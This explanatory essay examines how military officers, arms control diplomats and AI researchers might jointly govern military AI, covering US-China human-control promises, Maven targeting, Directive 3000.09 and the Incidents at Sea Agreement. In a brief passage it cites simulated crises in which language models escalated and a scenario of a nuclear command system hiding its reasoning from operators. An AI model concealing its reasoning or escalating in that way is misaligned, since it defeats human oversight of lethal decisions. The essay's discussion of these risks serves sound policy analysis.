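# How military leaders, arms control diplomats and AI researchers could govern military AI together

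## Why would soldiers, diplomats and AI researchers need one another?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that a state's armed forces develop or use. It includes weapons, software that helps commanders choose targets, and planning tools. American forces used it in the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to the South China Morning Post's *Could military AI use be agenda when Chinese and US leaders meet*. Governments have begun to discuss limits on such systems, and some researchers want three groups to devise those limits together: the officers who use the systems, the diplomats who negotiate with rival states, and the AI researchers who study how the systems fail. No organisation brings these groups together to do this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues for this collaboration. Fujimoto and Benz both work at the Pacific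 Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, and their work is a position paper that reports no experiment of its own.

A recent promise between two rivals, the United States and China, gives an idea of the work involved. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump had just rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how the promise would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, when he and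 Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House statement, quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this statement was not a formal agreement either.

If the two governments wanted to turn the Shenzhen sentence into a rule, someone would have to define "involved". Officers know most about that, because they know where a person stands in the chain of decisions before a launch, what that person sees, and how many minutes remain. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz retell the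 story as evidence for human control. It also shows that requiring a person to be "involved" secures little, because an officer who approved whatever the screen showed would have been involved too. But officers drafting the rule alone could bind only their own side, and Fujimoto and Benz expect competition to push military leaders towards replacing human operators with faster machines.

Diplomats can obtain the rival's consent, settle which operations count as "major", and agree on what happens when one side suspects a breach. Working alone, they may agree on wording that the two governments interpret differently. American and Chinese security experts who have met unofficially since 2019 found that they needed two parallel lists of definitions to understand each other, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Official talks in Geneva in 2024 went worse.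 The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Neither soldiers nor diplomats can determine whether the software leaves its user a real choice. A program that only recommends an attack may in practice decide it if its users cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. AI researchers can test for this, but they have no authority to negotiate, and an army has little reason to show them the systems it has deployed.

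A binding rule of this sort would be arms control, which covers agreements between possible adversaries to limit the development, testing, deployment or use of weapons. The best-known examples limit hardware, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Limits on conduct also count, and *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the "employment" of weapons in its definition.

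Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but the treaty banned only one, the SS-20. Specialists developed equipment that could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, but nobody has an instrument that detects whether a human made a decision.

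Where verification isn't possible, states can still take confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. One example is the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked, according to the experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even a simple telephone line would then need people at each end who could explain what the software did.

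### The argument for giving researchers a leading role

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past but is not prepared for AI. They conclude that the present risks of military AI call for new diplomatic approaches and technical tools, and that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing them, together with experts in arms control diplomacy.

The paper's most important claim, that arms control has made war less likely, is also its least defended. Fujimoto and Benz list treaties and say that such measures have "demonstrably" had this effect, but they do not compare the Cold War with how it might have gone without treaties. Nuclear deterrence or luck may have kept the peace. They quote a remark that deterrence is hard to study because it succeeds when nothing happens, and the same is true of arms control. Later they concede that their core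 premise "may be incorrect". They also blur the premise by naming, as a prominent example of military AI arms control, a scheme in which states sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance in AI, which is a threat that requires no one's agreement.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) is more convincing when it argues that arms control is unprepared for AI. Verification has relied on physical measurements that trained people can repeat, and AI offers nothing comparable. Attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper compares AI with biology, where private firms hold much of the expertise, research capabilities have spread around the world, and the same techniques serve medicine and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification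 regime. The paper adds that arms control institutions are weak. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Three months later, negotiators at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty cut every mention of AI from their draft and still failed to agree on a final document.

Fujimoto and Benz base their claim that new tools are necessary on laboratory work, including simulated crises in which language models escalated, and on scenarios of their own, such as a nuclear command system that hides its reasoning from its operators. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to fielded systems. Their point about accidents is less speculative. After a dangerous incident, governments normally exchange evidence until they agree on what happened. A government that cannot explain why its own software failed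 cannot do this or credibly promise that the failure will not recur.

If arms control lacks technical tools, people with technical knowledge must build them, but the conclusion that they should lead does not follow. For example, specialists built the neutron detector, but governments decided which missile to ban. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Dong, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) make a more modest request for rules that draw on technical knowledge.

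Fujimoto and Benz say little about officers. In the abstract, they call for military leaders to join diplomats and AI researchers. After that, officers appear only as people under pressure to automate, in the example of Petrov, and in a passing list of those who might join an epistemic community, a network of experts who share knowledge, standards of proof and a policy aim. The formal mechanism they propose would link AI safety researchers with arms control specialists, but not with officers. They ask a good question, whether a military AI system could permit disobedience like Petrov's, but give officers no role in answering it. The case for including officers therefore has to come from outside their paper.

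### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Part of that case rests on three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which Fujimoto and Benz take from *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). Henry Kissinger negotiated with the Soviet Union as US secretary of state, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard.

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, a diplomat with questions about warheads could ask a government laboratory. A diplomat who needs to know how an advanced model behaves under pressure must often ask researchers at competing companies, some of which have formed partnerships with defence contractors. Kissinger and Allison are sure that such companies will give national interests too little weight, while Fujimoto and Benz say only that they may. Either way, researchers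 can no longer serve simply as the state's advisers, because many belong to organisations with their own interests. A government has to reach an understanding with those organisations before it can promise other countries much.

Inspectors can count nuclear weapons, but software is intangible and its deployment is hard to observe. So a diplomat cannot sensibly propose a limit on military AI before a researcher has said whether anyone could detect a breach and an officer has said what sensitive information an inspection would reveal.

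However, AI also depends on chips and data centres, which are as tangible as missiles. Fujimoto and Benz write that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, yet Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China had the computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* finds that AI has no counterpart to uranium, but that computing power comes closest. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that it tracks danger more closely there than in AI generally, but say that this still needs testing. Even if they are right, counting chips would not show whether a person approved a launch, which is what matters for a promise like the one in Shenzhen.

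The groups would also have to work at the same time because AI changes quickly. Arms control developed over decades, and Kissinger and Allison hold that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. With a slowly changing weapon, the groups can take turns. The army fields it, diplomats agree on a limit, and scientists build the instrument to check compliance. If they took turns with AI, the software could be obsolete by the time a treaty covered it. They would also need rules that age slowly. An officer's right to refuse a machine's recommendation, for example, should outlast any definition of a forbidden model. Timing also matters for officers because Shaw and colleagues warn that the room for restraint shrinks once nuclear planners have adopted a system.

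In their article, Kissinger and Allison ask for former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and the intelligence services, and place AI scientists in a separate American and Chinese advisory group. They do not propose a single body of soldiers, diplomats and AI researchers, although Fujimoto and Benz credit them with recommending a commission of AI, military and policy experts.

### The objection that arms control is futile

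All of this assumes that an agreement is worth having, which Codevilla (2015) disputes in *The Flaws of Arms Control*. He argues that wars come from conflicting objectives and that weapons are only means to those ends. Arms control is therefore "either superfluous, or futile", because states whose aims don't conflict don't need a treaty, and states whose aims do conflict will pursue them despite one. His main example is Germany, which rebuilt its forces after the Treaty of Versailles while inspectors watched and the victors declined to act.

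He also says that in the strategic arms talks of the 1970s, Kissinger chose to limit missile launchers because they were easy to verify. The Soviet Union then prepared to fill its permitted launchers with far more lethal missiles. If that account is right, the negotiators limited the wrong thing, which is a reason to distrust agreements that put ease of verification ahead of military significance. Officers are well placed to spot such an error before anyone signs.

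Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a recent version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would make the United States comply. They also think any slowdown would favour China because it is behind. The slowdown argument counts against limits on building AI, but much less against a promise about who launches an attack, which would not require either country to slow its research. The concern about cheating applies to both. Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with Fujimoto and Benz partly over what arms control is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as rival aims. Dodge and Hochberg judge agreements by advantage, while Fujimoto and Benz judge them by stability.

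Arms control might even do harm. Schofield (2000) argues in *Arms Control Failure and the Balance of Power* that uncertainty restrains states because an attacker must fear that third parties will interfere. Arms control makes relations more predictable, so a successful agreement can weaken that restraint and make war more likely. But Schofield also holds that arms control matters more as a system approaches two dominant powers. If Kissinger and Allison are right that AI has just two superpowers, this danger is smaller for an agreement between them. It grows again if Russia and its nuclear arsenal are also counted.

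Recent events partly support the sceptics. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* recounts that China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. A conflict of interests stopped the talks, as Codevilla would predict. Yet Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November, even though the dispute over Taiwan was no nearer a solution.

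Fujimoto and Benz reply that the political obstacles make the risks of military AI more urgent. They note that some security experts still believe in substantive agreements, and they call for compromise on all sides. If arms control is too risky for now, they say states should proceed cautiously with AI and keep talking. Elsewhere they concede that the time for arms control may not have come, and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative.

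Urgency is a reason to want an agreement, but it does not explain why a government with hostile aims would keep one, which was Codevilla's question. Dodge and Hochberg reject the advice to proceed cautiously. Earlier in the paper, Fujimoto and Benz offer a better answer when they suggest that each state might insist on human control in its rival's forces. A state could do so without trusting the rival's officers, as long as it feared the rival's autonomous systems more. Adversaries can share that interest while they disagree about everything else, and a promise that serves it would be neither superfluous nor futile. But the paper does not show that governments see their interests this way, or that the shared fear would outweigh the advantage of striking faster. It also does not explain why a commander should accept a slower system when nobody can check whether the other side has done the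 same.

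## What do military leaders contribute?

Military leaders are well placed to judge which limits on AI weapons would protect friendly troops. Commanders might accept such limits even if they would reject a slower weapon. Officers know how people use AI systems under pressure, help decide which weapons enter service and under what orders, and can deal directly with rival forces. Governments that suspect arms control would weaken them may also listen to an officer more readily than to a campaigner.

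Military leaders know the conditions in which AI models are used, which standard tests leave out. According to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), such tests reveal little about how the models behave in a military hierarchy under time pressure. They also miss how people under stress rely too heavily on a machine, fix on its first answer, or lose skills they no longer practise. Researchers can measure these effects, but they need officers to describe the setting, including who is in the room, how long they have been awake, and whether a captain can contradict a colonel.

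### A targeting decision, step by step

During the US-Israeli strikes on Iran between February and April 2026, American commanders used decision-support systems, which are software that analyses information or recommends actions to a commander, who formally decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American operation, said in March that AI tools sifted data in seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He did not name the tools, DefenseScoop noted. The name Maven comes from press reports. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) says that American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, to help identify targets. Central Command's fact sheets on the war do not list Maven, but they say that they omit some capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*.

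Maven's functions are better established. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a video that ABC 17 News described. It identified possible targets and moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems.

None of these statements reveals how long an officer spent on each target in Iran, or how often one refused. Those are the facts that would give content to human control, the requirement, which states define differently, that people keep effective judgement over the use of force. In a simplified targeting decision, an officer could specify it at six points:

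1. Before the operation, commanders issue rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against what their forces may use force. Here an officer can list the kinds of target that the software may propose, and the rank that must approve each kind.
2. The software searches images and other data and flags what a Central Command spokesman called "points of interest", in a report reposted by Jewish World Review. An analyst then judges whether the flagged object is what it seems. An officer can specify what the analyst's screen has to show, such as the age of the image, any evidence against the identification, and whether an independent source supports it.
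3. The proposed target enters the workflow, where staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and take legal advice. Each of them may assume that someone earlier checked the identification, so an officer can make one named person answerable for it.
4. A commander receives the file. If the software and staff send one commander sixty files an hour, that leaves a minute for each, whatever the rules say about judgement. An officer can set a minimum time or cap the number of files.
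5. The commander approves or refuses. Someone who has to justify every refusal but no approval has little real power to refuse. An officer can change that by requiring the same explanation for both.
6. After the strike, staff compare the result with the recommendation. An officer can insist that they also keep a record of refusals, because a commander who has not refused anything in a thousand files may have stopped reading them.

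Speed puts most of these safeguards at risk. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control when AI leaves less time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). But the armed forces also value the software for its speed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American officials credited Maven's speed with letting them disable Iranian forces before those forces could recover. An officer who asks for a minimum time per target would be giving up part of that advantage, and can estimate the loss better than an outsider can.

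### Authority over weapons and rules

Armed forces can put requirements for military AI into effect without a treaty, through the specifications they give manufacturers, the tests they demand, and the orders they issue. Their lawyers also review new weapons to check that the law of war permits their use.

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American rule for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. Under the 2023 version, most autonomous weapons need approval from two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development, and again before they enter service. The vice chairman, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, is the only member of the armed forces among the three. Operators must also be able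 to see which actions they perform and which the system performs, and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*.

The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who determines it. Officers could fill that gap with detail like that in the six steps above, but outsiders would find it hard to learn whether they had. A reporter asked for months how the new reviews were working, and the Pentagon would not discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

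The directive governs weapons, so it doesn't cover software like Maven, which only makes recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon would have to change its definitions to do that.

The Pentagon has an opportunity because its January 2023 directive is under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but in early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders accountable for protecting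 citizens' rights.

A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, arguing for careful testing on grounds an officer would recognise. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to autonomous weapons killing American troops. An adversary might even manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an accident on an ally's territory and lead the ally to restrict American bases or flights. The letter cites no such incident. Still, careful testing is a form of restraint that does not depend on trusting the enemy, because an army benefits from weapons that do not attack its own side, whatever its rival does.

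### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The navies of the Cold War provide the best record of what officers can achieve with a rival. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, aircraft passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening manoeuvres. Any of these encounters could have started a battle that neither government wanted.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during Richard Nixon's summit with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow. Warner, the civilian secretary of the US Navy, had also negotiated for the United States, so officers did not reach the agreement alone.

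Naval staffs did much of the work, however. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the talks needed only two sessions of nine days each because naval staffs kept the discussion practical and out of the political limelight. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018), reviewing a history by David Winkler, describes a less smooth process, with tedious drafting and each country wanting things that the other did not. Both accounts can be true, since the sessions were short but Moscow took more than two years to agree to them, and American agencies also had to settle their own position.

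The agreement set rules for how captains and pilots behaved near one another. They had to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and avoid manoeuvres in heavy sea traffic. Ships watching the other navy had to keep a safe distance. The agreement also banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. After a collision or other incident, each navy had to send information to the other through the naval attachés at the embassies in Washington and Moscow. The agreement was a confidence-building measure and did not limit the number or type of ships.

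The agreement also required an annual meeting to review compliance. American and Russian naval delegations still met decades later to go through the past year's interceptions and close encounters, as the U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* describes. In June 2016, the American delegation used the meeting to object to several aggressive Russian approaches. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, said it was a chance to tell the Russians that "that type of behavior is just not helpful", as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reported. The two navies met again in Washington in July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met in Moscow in May 2021, according to a navy statement reposted by MilitarySpot (2021). That appears to be the latest meeting on public record. The fiftieth anniversary fell three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine,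 and Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, contrasted the lack of celebrations with the vodka toasts of ten years earlier.

The Naval Historical Foundation's reviewer concludes that the agreement lessened tension without eliminating it, and notes that Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That number is hard to interpret because it includes encounters with China, which never joined the agreement, and because the review gives no comparable count for the years before 1972. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, called the Russian close passes of that year "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. He knows the subject well, but he had addressed the two delegations at their fortieth-anniversary meeting, so he was hardly a detached observer. The two navies had fought no battles before 1972 either, so the absence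 of battles since then doesn't show that the agreement worked. The firmest conclusion is that officers from hostile states kept a channel open for half a century and used it to complain about specific acts, including after Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

### Could autonomous systems have a similar agreement?

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 accord. In one such incident, during a recent US Navy test, a drone caused a tugboat to capsize, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the tugboat had been Chinese or Russian, its government would have had to guess whether the drone was following orders or had malfunctioned.

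The 1972 agreement governed conduct that the other side could see, and that feature would transfer well to military AI. A captain whose ship had to swerve knew at once that someone had broken the rule, so neither navy needed inspectors. A rule that an uncrewed boat must keep a safe distance would work the same way, because a captain could see the boat's course without knowing whether a program or a remote pilot had chosen it. An agreement of this kind would do little for the promise that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen, because that promise concerns who took a decision, which the other side cannot see.

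The yearly review would be harder to reproduce. In 1972 each navy could ask its own captain what had happened, but with an autonomous boat it would need data from the machine and people able to interpret them, and armed forces do not always have either. Tech Policy Press recounts that when reporters pressed the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. Two delegations that knew so little could not learn much from each other. AI researchers would have to help write the requirement for records before officers could hold a useful review.

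The phrase "safe distance" also relied on the judgement of trained sailors, who share a sense of what is dangerous. Programmers would need a number or many examples, and two navies might choose differently.

Political conditions matter too. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposed copying the U.S.-Soviet accord with Beijing, partly because the Americans and Soviets both wanted free access to the world's oceans, whereas American and Chinese readings of the law of the sea are irreconcilable. It also argued that China's navy lacked the Soviet navy's global reach. That argument is much weaker today, but the legal objection still applies. If one side thinks the other's drone has no right to be in an area, rules for passing it safely may look like permission for it to be there. The disagreement did not prevent all contact, since the two countries had already set up military consultations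 on maritime safety in 1998.

### Shanahan on AI in nuclear operations

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, was the founding director of Project Maven, from which the Maven Smart System takes its name, and of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, according to CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026). This experience gives him unusual authority on military AI and makes him hard to dismiss as an opponent of it.

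Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan addressed an Arms Control Association event in Washington on 11 September 2026 (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). His main worry was that AI might change the information that reaches commanders, and so influence what they believe, while also speeding up their decisions and acting for people more and more. He considered this a greater danger than a machine with authority to launch nuclear weapons. Much of it could happen outside nuclear forces, in the conventional command and surveillance systems that inform nuclear decisions.

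He distinguished nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible, and argued that advanced AI can affect both. Advanced models worsen people's familiar tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They also add a danger he called "epistemic capture", which he considered more insidious and which fits his warning about what commanders come to believe. He called the agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons an important starting point, and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin to turn it into concrete measures.

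If Shanahan is right, a rule requiring a human decision is not enough. Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet warning in 1983 because he had independent reasons to distrust it. An officer whose warning, intelligence summary and list of options all come from connected AI systems may have no independent reason to doubt any of them. The rule would also have to protect a separate source of information, not only the person's right to decide. Shanahan offered expert judgement rather than data, and AI may not yet be used much in nuclear work. An interview by War on the Rocks (2026) describes that use as a low priority at the Pentagon for now.

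The conservative Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* takes a more favourable view of this use of AI, yet it quotes Shanahan at length. This is modest evidence that people who are wary of limits listen to a former commander, though not that he changes their minds.

### What officers can say, and what they may resist

Serving officers mostly defend current policy in public. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior US Air Force officer responsible for nuclear matters, promised that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces called AI "integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers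 of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Both remarks are compatible with Shanahan's, but he could also explain why a human decision may not be enough.

Officers can remain supportive of military AI after they retire. The retired general Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it handles data much faster than people can. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Retired officers are also freer to disagree and to meet people whom a serving officer could meet only on orders. Shanahan has taken part in unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese, the subject of CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). But retired officers cannot commit a force to anything, they must still keep its secrets, and their knowledge of its systems soon becomes outdated. A joint body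 would need both groups, because serving officers have authority and retired officers can speak more candidly.

Serving officers also work in institutions that reward capability. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In September he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to have it operating by October 2027 under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime, and to give the armed services instructions on careers in robotics. The command will offer new posts to ambitious officers, but none of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing.

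Many officers will also think restraint endangers their troops. If an enemy drone swarm can attack in seconds, a rule that makes the defender wait for a human decision may get soldiers killed, and the officer will be held responsible. Gallego's argument about friendly fire does not remove this worry, because it justifies careful testing, which an army can adopt alone, but not a limit that slows a reliable weapon.

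Officers have accepted limits that they helped shape. France's defence ethics committee, which includes generals as well as civilians, advised the government in 2021 to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. The committee accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions, so following its advice meant giving up little that French forces wanted.

Governments decide whether their officers may share their private views with a rival. When UN member states met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, Klare reports. The United States did not attend, so no American officer was there to respond on its behalf.

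## What do arms control diplomats contribute?

Officers can propose a rule that their own forces would accept, but the rival government has to accept it too. Arms control diplomats find out what that government wants and fears, choose the form of an agreement, and draft wording that both governments can approve. They also arrange for each side to give or reveal something in return for the same from the other, and they try to keep a line of communication open when relations worsen.

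The AI dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 needs all of this work. The two governments announced it before settling how it would operate, and they still have most of the drafting to do. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States.

### From the nuclear statement to the incident channel

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised a working group on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Five months later CNAS (2024), an American think tank, found that the two governments had made little progress in defining it. The official talks in Geneva that spring went badly. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

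Their statement relied on shared interests. Each government would be in danger if the other let a machine start a nuclear war, and neither has said it wants to give a machine that power, so the promise required little of either. It also covered a single decision, which left less room for argument about its scope. But the two governments did not define "human control", and their promise did not cover the software that informs a leader's decision, which was Shanahan's main worry.

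In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that American officials there proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and Xi approved a dialogue and an incident channel later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

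### Finding an overlap of interests

American and Chinese supporters of the dialogue disagree about where it should begin. CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject, because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Tsinghua CISS would begin with the misuse of AI by non-state actors, for example in cyberattacks or biology.

Criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and the two governments can discuss them without revealing anything about their own weapons. Military AI is a more sensitive subject, but a misunderstanding about it could start a war. The word "incident" covers both subjects, so Trump and Xi could approve a channel without deciding which subject it was for, though their officials will have to decide later.

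Governments can also want the same talks for conflicting reasons. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials believe AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to send delegates who know little. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder progress, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It would help if both sides handed over the same kind of document on the same day, so that neither had to go first.

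### A treaty, a declaration or a confidence-building measure?

A treaty legally binds governments. It usually takes long negotiations and, in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the senators who vote. It makes most sense when each side would suffer badly from the other's cheating and could detect it in time. A political declaration, such as the 2024 statement, is a public promise without legal force. Governments can use one to state a shared principle when they cannot check whether the others follow it. If the main danger is that one side will misread the other, a confidence-building measure may be enough.

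Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* separates measures that make a military AI crisis less likely from measures that reduce the harm once a crisis has begun. A ban on letting AI launch attacks would help prevent a crisis, while a warning channel would mainly help after something had gone wrong.

Lonergan argues that the September agreement is a confidence-building measure, not arms control. It would not restrain either country's AI research or change the balance of AI power between them, and it has no means of enforcement or verification. She is right by the usual definitions. Dodge and Hochberg's worry about Chinese cheating therefore does not apply, because the channel sets no limit for China to break. Either government could still undermine it by staying silent or sending a false explanation.

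Lonergan has some hope because Washington and Beijing both worry about AI in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of miscalculation and escalation. She also thinks the confidence-building measures of the Cold War can help in judging the prospects for new ones. But she has doubts because the two countries are competing over AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. AI could give both armed forces advantages in intelligence, targeting and command. Lonergan adds that Beijing judges AI partly by its risks to the Communist Party's rule, so Chinese officials may want to raise incidents that Washington would regard as ordinary political speech.

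The shared fear explains why both governments agreed to talk. But the channel would require a government to admit to a failure in its own forces, and the fear is weaker evidence that either would do that.

### One agreement in two versions

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American account of the September agreement. China's State Council published its own. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the wording differs in several places:

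| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The State Council still wrote "AI". The difference is harmless if both governments treat the terms as synonyms. But many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an American official could later argue that a stray drone with ordinary navigation software contained no "SI" and that its crash required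 no warning.

The US and Chinese governments also have different aims for the talks. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

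Bessent gave two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November. He said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but in the same interview he spoke of "major military actions", AsiaOne reported. A rule about any military decision would cover a program that reroutes a supply convoy, whereas a rule about major actions might cover only the start of an attack.

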